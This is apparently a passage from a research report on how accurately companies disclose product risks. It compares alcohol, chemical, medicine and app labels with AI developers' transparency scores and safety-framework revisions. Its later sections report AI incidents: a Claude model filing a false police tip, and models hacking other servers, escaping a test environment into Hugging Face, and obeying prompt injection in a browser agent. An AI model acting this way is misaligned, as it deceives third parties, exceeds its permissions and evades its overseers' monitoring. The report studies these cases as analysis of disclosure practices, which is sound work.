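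The errors in these studies mostly favour the developer, though this may partly be because developers who declare too little are easier to find than those who declare too much. A researcher who runs an app for a few minutes can catch it sending undeclared data, but can't easily show that it never collects something listed on its label.

Developers have a commercial motive to declare too little. *Honesty is the Best Policy* cites research showing that people are less likely to want an app if its label discloses sensitive data. It also reports that the mismatches in the study of 5,102 apps particularly involved location, user IDs and device IDs, which are all useful for advertising. But developers often build apps with advertising companies' code, which may collect this data without their knowledge, so the mismatches could reflect carelessness as well as concealment.

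### Telling bias from neglect

Omissions are weak evidence of bias because leaving something out takes no effort. A supplier who hurries through a form will leave out some hazards, which makes the product look safer even if the supplier never thought about sales. Reassuring statements are stronger evidence because someone has to write them, so the alcohol websites' suggestions about other causes matter more than their missing sections on fetal alcohol syndrome.

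Omissions are also more likely to be deliberate if they are concentrated where they help sales most. Of the 26 alcohol organisations, 21 gave no information or misleading information about breast cancer, and 22 did so about bowel cancer. Petticrew and colleagues suspect that the companies were protecting their sales to women. Neglect could produce a similar pattern, because the international agency added these two cancers 19 years after the others and old pages might be out of date. But nine more years had passed by the time of the study, and some sites disputed the breast cancer evidence in detail, so their writers obviously knew about it.

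The alcohol pages therefore provide the best evidence of bias among the four kinds of document. The faults in data sheets and privacy labels look more like neglect, although commercial interest can affect which mistakes a company corrects. A company will lose sales if a label wrongly frightens customers, so it has a reason to fix the label, but it loses nothing by leaving out a hazard until someone complains or gets hurt. Even if the original mistakes were random, those left uncorrected could come to favour the seller over time.

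### Are checkable warnings more accurate?

Companies might be more careful about claims that outsiders can easily check. The table compares the four kinds of document on how easily outsiders can check their claims and on other conditions that might affect accuracy.

| Document | Regulator's approval before use | Legal liability | Ease of outside checking | Threat to sales | Direction of known errors |
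|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol health pages | No | Uncertain | Easy, using published reviews | High | Favour the seller, with some active reassurance |
| Chemical data sheets | No, but inspectors check some later | Specific duty to be accurate | Easy for known chemicals, but finding unlisted ones takes laboratory work | Varies, since many buyers need the chemical | Mostly omissions, often consistent with neglect |
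| Medicine labels | Yes | High | Hard without the trial data | High | Delayed warnings favour the seller, but liability encourages excessive ones |
| App privacy labels | No | Store rules and general consumer law | Fairly easy, by recording data traffic | Moderate | Mostly omissions, often consistent with neglect |

A system card has no regulator's approval either, although some AI-specific transparency laws now require developers to publish safety information.

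The comparison does not support the rule that documents are more accurate when they are easier to check. Anyone with an expert review can check an alcohol page, and researchers can test thousands of apps, but both kinds of document had many errors. The error rates aren't comparable, because the 24 out of 26 for alcohol counts organisations with significant faults, while the 35% for European data sheets includes minor ones. Medicine labels have the strictest checks, but without a comparable error rate we can't tell how much those checks help.

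Data sheets provide some support for the rule, because they had fewer faults in the parts a buyer could easily check. According to ECHA, only 5% of the sheets in the 2023 inspections were in the wrong language, which any buyer would notice. Of the sheets that had to cover nano-sized particles, 67% gave too little information, and nearly half of those that had to cover hormone disruption lacked the required information. But choosing the right language is also much easier than describing a nanomaterial, and the requirements on nanomaterials and hormones were new.

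Compliance may have improved as European countries kept inspecting. An earlier inspection project found faults in 52% of sheets, compared with 35% in 2023. ECHA officials credit common rules, work by the industry and continued enforcement, but warn that the projects checked different things. Most of the suppliers at fault in 2023 received only written advice, so it isn't clear how much they feared being caught.

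The evidence therefore only suggests that checking improves accuracy. A document that outsiders could check may still go unchecked, and a company may not care about the result if customers never hear of it. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* cites research finding that most users did not know Apple's privacy labels existed. A regulator could test the effect by telling a random half of chemical suppliers to expect an inspection, then comparing the two groups' data sheets a year later.

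## What do AI developers' safety documents disclose and omit?

AI developers publish test results on their models' abilities more readily than results on the models' risks, and they publish safety policies more readily than evidence that the policies work. Researchers have measured this by listing facts a developer could publish and checking which ones it has published. This method is good at finding omissions, but a company can get credit for a claim that nobody has verified.

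### Why the average transparency score fell

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that people build other products on. Thirty-four questions were about what went into the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 were about the model and its release, including its abilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 were about how people use it. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The average score was 40.7, down from 58 in the 2024 edition.

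About half of that fall comes from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI to the index, which averaged 21.5 among them. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49 in 2025, so the four additions lowered the overall average by more than eight points.

The returning companies also scored lower than before, but they faced a different test. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, revised 36 and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making some questions harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point for vaguely describing what its model can do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

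IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and that of Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72, even though the test was harder. Scores fell for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, whose average dropped from 50.5 to 35. The score of the ninth returning company, AI21 Labs, fell slightly.

The researchers' method of gathering information also changed. In 2024 every company filed its own report for the index and could include facts it had never published. In 2025 only seven companies filed reports, and the researchers had to search public sources for the other six. The companies that filed scored 54 on average, and the others scored 25. Companies that decline to take part may be more secretive anyway, but the gap was much smaller on six items that would be public in any case, where companies that filed averaged 4.6 and the others 3.5. Mistral stopped filing and its score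 fell from 55 to 18, though Anthropic also stopped and lost only five points.

The clearest evidence of a real decline is information that companies have stopped publishing. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. The GPT-4 system card describes how staff and automated systems catch people who misuse the model, and the card for a later model, o3, contains much less about this. A few examples can't show how much of the overall fall was real. Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 questions would give a better estimate. Until someone does that, the drop from 58 to 40 is weak evidence that the industry as a whole became more secretive.

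The total is also a poor guide to safety reporting, because a third of the points are for training data, computing power and similar inputs. OpenAI and Meta had similar totals, 35 and 31. But OpenAI earned three of the five points on risks and four of the five on safeguards, while Meta earned one on risks and none on safeguards.

### Abilities before risks, and policies before results

The individual questions are more useful here than the total. The table shows how many of the 13 companies disclosed each item.

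| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of ability tests, at release | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |

Four companies published risk results, and three times as many published ability results. Wan and colleagues suggest that good ability scores help sell a model, while publishing its risks could invite lawsuits. Results published after a model's release did not count, so more than four companies have reported risk results at some point. That rule is strict but reasonable, since customers start using a model on the day it comes out.

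The gap between policies and results also appears in products built on these models. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the developers of 30 AI agents had made public by the end of 2025, but did not test the agents. These products use a model to carry out tasks such as filling in web forms or editing files. Fifteen agents had documentation that referred to a safety framework, but 25 had no published results from the developer's own safety tests. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, 240 items in all, and found nothing for 135 of them.

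Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the others run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish system cards for those models. But an agent's safety also depends on its tools, its memory and what it may do without permission. Perplexity's browser, Comet, carries out whole tasks without stopping for approval. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. Security researchers had shown that Comet could follow commands in the text of a malicious web page. Someone who read only the system card for the underlying model would probably not have learned of this vulnerability.

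University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes Staufer saying that developers are "much more forthcoming" about what their agents can do. The numbers support this only modestly, because just nine of the 30 agents had published scores on ability tests, and most had no published results for either ability or safety.

Companies may have run some of the missing safety tests without publishing the results. HubSpot, which sells business software, disclosed that an outside firm had tested the security of its agents but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. Business customers may be able to get more information by asking, but members of the public can't.

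Chinese developers publish especially few safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the models. Many of the models were presumably variants of one another, since the companies averaged 95 releases each, and the companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

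A published safety policy may commit a company to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice in the group on every criterion. The companies have different strengths, so each could improve a lot by adopting commitments that a competitor has already made.

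Companies had the most room to improve in governance, where the combined score was 75% and the median was 20%. For example, Anthropic earned 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median company earned nothing. Copying a rival would help less with analysing risk, where even the combined score was 39%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which gives outsiders little to hold a company to.

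The 54% is probably a little too high, because choosing the highest of 12 scores tends to pick out ones that the markers scored too generously. The 18% reflects a demanding standard, which Siméon Campos, one of the paper's authors, had helped to propose. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. Comparing companies is therefore more informative than looking at the median alone. The scores also measure what companies had promised, not what they did.

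Mamirov and colleagues also found that the largest gaps in model documentation were in safety, with the most points lost on deception, hallucinations and child safety. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of the total score, which somewhat exaggerates these gaps because a document with little detail has the most points to lose there.

### Long documents that report failures

The largest AI companies are often exceptions to this pattern. Claude Code was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found all eight kinds of safety information, while Manus and Moonshot AI had published just one each. Big companies also report bad news about their own models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported that their models' written reasoning was becoming harder to monitor.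 However, none of them published all five measurements the researchers wanted, and outsiders could hardly repeat the tests.

Some companies also publish detailed accounts of misuse. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes an Anthropic report from September on threats the company had disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic gains little commercially from telling customers about such misuse, though it may gain a reputation for vigilance. The report covers cases Anthropic caught, so it can't show how much misuse went unnoticed.

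Companies sometimes acknowledge that they are withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions in the transparency index by stating that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals, such as the danger that competitors could work out its methods from the amount of computing power it used. Acknowledging an omission misleads readers less than silence would. However, most of the stated reasons concerned trade secrets about how the companies build models, and protecting those secrets doesn't obviously justify withholding safety test results.

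Publishing more can make a company look worse, because journalists and critics can quote the failures in a 200-page system card but have nothing to quote from a company that published no card. Comparing the number of known problems at two companies is therefore misleading unless both looked equally hard for problems and published their findings equally fully.

### What outsiders add

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared first-party evaluations, which developers carry out themselves, with third-party evaluations by outside bodies. They examined 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model and 183 later sources, of which 152 came entirely from outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven social impacts, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content.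 They left out dangers such as help with biological weapons.

Developers' reporting on these impacts was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined for bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. Some of this difference arises because the researchers searched for outside papers on each topic, and a paper about bias naturally goes deeper into bias than a release report that has to cover everything. The comparison still helps someone decide where to look for information on bias.

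Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows exactly where its training data came from or how much it spent on training. Developers told Reuel and colleagues in interviews that such disclosures often get low priority unless they help customers adopt the product or satisfy a regulator. Wan and colleagues found that ten of the 13 companies they studied had published none of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their models.

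Most developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't include outside evaluations in their technical reports. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 such reports and found an outside evaluation in only eight. The study mainly checked whether claims of technical novelty had supporting evidence, so it counted any outside evaluation, whether or not it concerned safety.

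The 40 reports were randomly sampled from 64, so chance is unlikely to have skewed the results much. But all 64 came from models whose documentation linked to a research paper, which excluded the least documented models. Some of the reports dated from as early as 2020, so the study doesn't show how common outside testing was in 2026. Language models coded all the reports, and no human checked their coding, though a program confirmed that the passages they quoted appeared in the reports.

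### Graders with interests of their own

Organisations that grade AI companies can have interests too. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and organised a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts read the evidence, decided how much weight to give each indicator, and graded each company in six areas.

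Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The worst grades were for "existential safety", or plans to prevent a catastrophe from very advanced AI. Six companies got an F in that area, and none did better than a D+. No company got a higher grade for assessing risks than for sharing information, which includes signing voluntary codes. This fits the pattern of policies coming before evidence.

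Two of the ten indicators on information sharing were whether the company had endorsed the superintelligence statement and whether it had answered the institute's own survey. A company could reasonably decline both and still describe its products honestly. The five companies that answered the survey also had the five highest overall grades, although fifth and sixth place were almost tied. Answering gave the experts more evidence, and companies with good practices had more reason to answer. The institute kept the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

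Partnership on AI has a different potential bias, because its partners include AI companies. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), staff reviewed what 13 organisations had published about the effects of their models after release. They measured progress against Partnership on AI's own 2023 guidance, and separated the leaders in each practice from the rest of the field. Leaders had made "significant" progress on publishing how people use their models and "moderate" progress on reporting incidents. In the summary, the rest of the field's progress on usage information is "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another, so small differences between grades probably don't mean much.

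The campaign group gave failing grades, while Partnership on AI, which has company partners, gave gentler ones. They graded different things, so this isn't evidence that either was unfair. Partnership on AI's main criticism is also quite severe. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. That finding deserves more weight because Partnership on AI has a reason to be kind to AI companies.

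### Does a higher score mean more accurate claims?

No published study seems to have tested whether companies with higher disclosure scores make more accurate claims. On health websites, visible signs of credibility were only weakly related to accuracy, so researchers can't assume a connection for AI companies. To test for one, they would need to repeat a sample of published evaluations from high-scoring and low-scoring companies. They would then compare the share of results that held up rather than the number of errors, because a company that publishes 200 results has more chances to be wrong than one that publishes ten. The lowest-scoring companies might not have published enough results to test.

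The Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies on information sharing and current harms, using both companies' documents and outside safety benchmarks to assess harms. Companies that shared more information tended to do better on harms, with a correlation of about 0.8 between the two grades on the usual grade-point scale. This is only weak evidence that more open companies have safer products, because the sample is small and the same experts gave both sets of grades, so a good impression in one area could have influenced the other. A company with safer products could still exaggerate how safe they are.

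Türkoğlu came closer to assessing whether individual claims are true by checking whether each one had support. The 40 reports contained 73 claims that a new design or training method was an improvement. Only 19 had a test that changed that feature and kept the model's size and training data the same. Another 20 had a comparison in which other things also changed, and 34 had no comparison. Türkoğlu points out that an untested claim may still be true, but a reader has little reason to rely on it. Nobody appears to have done the same for the safety claims in system cards.

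A high score can also reflect the effort a company puts into the scoring process. After companies saw their draft scores in the transparency index and replied, the average rose by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. Low scores can partly reflect how hard the information is to find. For the six companies that didn't file reports, an automated search found relevant information that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, and an ordinary customer would presumably miss even more.

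IBM's score of 95 is a record, but a developer can earn a point without revealing much about safety. To answer the question about risk tests, IBM listed seven results, from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, on a scale where higher is better. It would have earned the same point for terrible results, or for results it had copied incorrectly. Wan and colleagues were scoring Granite 3.3, but the results they quote are for Granite 3.0, an earlier version.

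## Do the omissions and revisions favour the AI developer?

Disclosure scores describe a company's documents at one moment, but companies keep revising those documents. Few readers compare a new safety framework with the old one line by line, so most rely on the company's own summary of what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often these summaries omit a change and whether the omitted changes tend to favour the company.

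### Changes that the summary misses

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the companies' changelogs and blog posts about each revision. Seven of the companies had published more than one version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu traced the changes in 12 of those pairs. For each of 710 commitments, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, tightened, loosened, moved, dropped or added it. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firm the promise is (such as replacing "will" with "may"), what the company will disclose, or what the company must do in response to a test result.

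xAI published no account of its four revisions. The other eight revisions had 392 material changes, and the companies described some of them plainly. Meta, for example, had promised not to release a model it rated as high-risk, and its changelog states that this changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Other descriptions were vague. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of how to improve its framework every six months and now promises one every twelve, but its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence". Some changes didn't appear at all. OpenAI replaced a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a clause on outside evaluation that leaves the decision to the company. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

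The companies identified 140 of the 392 changes clearly and 134 vaguely, and did not mention the other 118. Under the study's strict standard, changes that were mentioned only vaguely also count as silent, which brings the total to 252 (64%). Under the lenient standard, only the 118 unmentioned changes (30%) do. The lenient figure is better for readers who have both versions open and only need to know where to look, while the strict figure is better for those who read only the summary.

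Both figures depend on the unit counted. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, 49% were silent under the strict standard and 20% under the lenient one.

A company can also change its framework without issuing a new version. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 with an edited one under the same version number. The framework had covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, and the edit limited it to models that exceed them.

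### Anthropic's policy, from version 2.2 to version 3.0

The largest revision in the study was Anthropic's in February 2026, which made 86 material changes. It loosened, dropped or moved 56 commitments, tightened four and added 26. Anthropic's account of the revision described 28 of these changes clearly, 31 vaguely and 27 not at all. The share of silent changes was therefore 67% under the strict standard, which counts vague descriptions as silent, and 31% under the lenient one, which does not.

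Anthropic was open about the retreat. It wrote in its announcement that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

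Readers would have had more trouble finding the individual changes. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would pause training a sufficiently capable model until its security was good enough. The corresponding promise in version 3.0 applies only if Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. The announcement never uses the word "pause", but Zhu counts this change as clearly announced because Anthropic wrote that it would adopt "more realistic unilateral commitments". That phrase is also the only notice that Anthropic had dropped a promise to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) in some security situations. A reader could hardly have identified either promise from the announcement, so even the strict standard is fairly generous to the company.

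One of the vague cases is the rule for when Anthropic must reassess a model. Version 2.2 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in the effective computing power behind a model, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The announcement gives the new schedule of a risk report every three to six months but doesn't mention that Anthropic removed the fourfold trigger.

Anthropic left out some changes altogether, including the removal of its promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, where they are much less specific. The old text described independent testing by well-known experts and an audit of a sample of the security controls. The new text describes the company's controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

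A redline, which is a copy of the document with every edit marked, would have let readers find all of this. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions. Zhu traced one of those revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries clearly described only three.

A redline showing changes to a policy helps only if someone reads it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, a stricter tier of its safety system, by the time it reached the tier below, ASL-3. In May 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3 protections without keeping the promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and later added that it had defined the abilities that would trigger ASL-4, but the original promise also covered tests to give early warning of those abilities. Anthropic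 did not flag the dropped promise in its main list of past versions. It did discuss the change in a redline linked from the same page, but Obsolete added that fact only after publishing the article.

### Google DeepMind's "2x"

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, it covered any model that "can or has been used" to produce progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0, published in September 2025, it covers a model that "has been used" to produce progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, that the company had "sharpened" its definitions of such thresholds.

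Removing the "2x" matters less than it seems because it was only an example, and under the study's rules, changing an example isn't material if the rule stays the same. The other two edits probably matter more. The years 2020 to 2024 gave outsiders a fixed rate for comparison. If the rate of progress doubled by 2026 and then doubled again, it would be four times the 2020 to 2024 rate but only twice the 2026 rate, and "historical rates" could refer to either period.

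Removing "can" also seems to mean that a model crosses the threshold only after someone has used it to speed up research, even if tests had already shown that it could. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says the company may judge this threshold partly by how fast its own research is going, which fits that reading. This definition became both narrower and vaguer, although "sharpened" may fairly describe the definitions as a group.

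### Do companies announce good news more clearly?

Zhu found that companies weakened more commitments than they strengthened, and announced the weakenings less clearly. Across all 12 pairs, companies changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (75%). Where the company had published an account, 70% of these weakenings were silent under the strict standard, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Equal numbers of each, announced equally clearly, would have been good evidence against a self-serving pattern.

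The table shows the eight revisions with an account. The other changes are new commitments. The strict standard also applies to the last two columns.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Silent weakenings | Silent strengthenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 21 of 47 | 6 of 10 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 43 of 56 | 3 of 4 |
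| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 19 of 30 | 1 of 2 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 17 of 17 | 4 of 7 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 6 of 11 | 6 of 13 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% | 130 of 187 | 28 of 54 |

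The 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't mean that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. If every new commitment counts as tightening, companies tightened about 249 commitments and loosened 230. Without Meta, which added 57 commitments in one revision, loosening leads by 219 to 179. These counts also give every commitment the same weight. When Anthropic replaced its original policy in 2024, it changed a promise to pause scaling if its safety measures fell behind into a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". That change surely matters more than several new promises about paperwork, but the study found no mention of it in the company's account.

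The gap between weakenings and strengthenings also depends entirely on how vague announcements are counted. Under the lenient standard, which accepts them, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but to be less specific about weakenings.

Much of the gap also comes from one company, Google DeepMind, which clearly identified none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without its two revisions, the figures are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. The two figures were almost equal in Anthropic's 2.2 to 3.0 revision, and in its 2024 revision weakenings were easier to find than strengthenings. Companies also failed to clearly announce 62% of the commitments they added, even though these were good news, which looks more like careless summarising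 than concealment.

### Claude as the judge of Anthropic's policy

The study's biggest limitation is that no person other than its author, Zhu, coded the changes independently. Anthropic's model Claude did much of the coding, including that of Anthropic's own documents. Zhu checked this coding by running the model three more times, having fresh copies recode the disputed cases without seeing the earlier answers, and giving a sample of 50 to two other Claude models. Zhu, who had also proposed the hypothesis and written the coding rules, then settled the disagreements.

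All the models in these checks came from Anthropic, so their agreement can't rule out a shared bias. There is no obvious sign that they favoured the company. Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 187 weakenings in the table, and 93% of the changes to its existing commitments in version 3.0 counted as weakenings. Human coders or models from other developers could test properly for such a bias.

The hardest judgement was whether an announcement was clear or vague. The two other Claude models agreed with the final codes on this at about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The coding of vague mentions versus no mention also changed a lot. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to quote.

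The 392 changes also leave out the least transparent revisions, xAI's four with no account of what changed, and the most transparent, Anthropic's five with redlines. The study also has no comparison group, and banks or drug companies might describe changes to their own policies just as badly.

None of this shows what the companies intended. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures. Someone who has spent months designing a risk report will naturally describe it in detail and give only a sentence to the clauses it replaced.

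### Choosing the best score on a leaderboard

Developers also select results when they submit models to public leaderboards, and outsiders can partly check this. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. These scores measure how much people like a model's answers and have little to do with safety, but companies could select safety results in the same way.

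*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. It identified 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories.

Picking the best of several scores makes a model look better even if the versions are all the same. Each score depends partly on luck in which visitors vote and what they ask, so the highest score will usually come from a version that was lucky. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models on the leaderboard had scores between them. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model,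 the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The published margins of error imply that luck moves a score by a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. Meta's 27 models presumably differed from one another, which would raise the best score further, but some of that increase would be a real improvement. Nobody outside Meta and the leaderboard knows what the 27 scored, so the actual advantage is unknown. The simulations by Singh and colleagues don't settle its size, because their article gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

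Testing many versions and releasing the best is a sensible way to develop a product, but using the same votes to pick the winner and to advertise it biases the advertised score upwards. A fresh round of voting on the chosen version would remove most of that bias. The unpublished scores are a problem for the same reason as the missing antidepressant trials.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They began the investigation after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals, so they had an interest in the outcome. The experiment with identical copies requires the least trust in them, because anyone allowed to submit two models could repeat it.

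### Announced scores and independent ones

An outside tester may get a lower score than the developer announced even if the developer did not exaggerate. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that scores depend on the prompt's wording, the settings, how much text the model may write before it answers, and the software that lets it use tools. Companies rarely publish all of these details. Even with the same setup, repeated runs of most tests in one project had standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points. At the top of that range, two honest measurements of the same model would differ by more than four points about one time in 20.

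A single gap of two or three points is therefore no evidence of bias either way, but repeated gaps in the same direction would be. If outsiders repeated 50 announced results and scored lower on 40 of them, chance would be a poor explanation. Some of those gaps could still be innocent, because a developer knows which prompts suit its model and an outsider may not. Lambert advises readers to treat models with slightly different announced scores as equivalent.

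Whether a high or low score suits a company also depends on the test. A high score for programming helps it sell a model, but a high score for hacking can force it to add safeguards or delay a release. A self-serving developer would therefore understate the model's hacking ability, perhaps just by not trying very hard to bring it out in full.

### When companies report their own failures

Companies sometimes publish failures that outsiders were unlikely to discover, as Anthropic did on 9 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message,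 in which the model wrote that it remembered "seeing someone matching the description", although the page had no description. Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it.

Anthropic also disclosed that its models had exploited flaws in other organisations' servers and got around restrictions on paid data. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. But the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. The public report came 83 days after the tip. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it,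 since a message in a spam folder would probably never have become news, but the company was slow to act.

An admission is weaker evidence of openness if someone else already knows about the problem. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could not have expected to keep it secret.

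Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and that Anthropic found and disclosed three incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic called the models' actions "misaligned" and released a transcript for others to study, but it also judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

The review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, but it covered only cybersecurity evaluations. It therefore did not include the false tip, which had already happened in a different kind of test and did not become public until October. Anthropic apparently did not know about the three incidents until a competitor's problems prompted it to look. If a company hasn't searched its records, the lack of reported incidents is poor evidence that none occurred.

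The number of incidents a company publishes is the number that happened, multiplied by the share it notices and the share of those it publishes. Suppose a company publishes five. If it notices half of its incidents and publishes four-fifths of those, about 12 happened. If it notices only one in ten and publishes the same share, about 60 happened. Voluntary admissions show that the company publishes some of what it finds, but readers can't work out either share from them.

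Outsiders could estimate the two shares together by finding incidents independently. If the owners of affected websites found ten incidents in their own logs, and the developer had already disclosed six of them, outsiders could reasonably guess that it had disclosed about 60% of all its incidents. That guess would probably be too high, because website owners are more likely to notice conspicuous incidents, which the developer is also more likely to find.

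## How do AI developers' incentives differ from those of other sellers?

A company that publishes only some of its incidents is counting on readers not to assume the worst about the rest. Economists have a well-known argument that readers should assume the worst, which would push sellers to publish nearly everything. The argument doesn't always hold, since some antidepressant trials were never published.

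### Why silence should give a seller away

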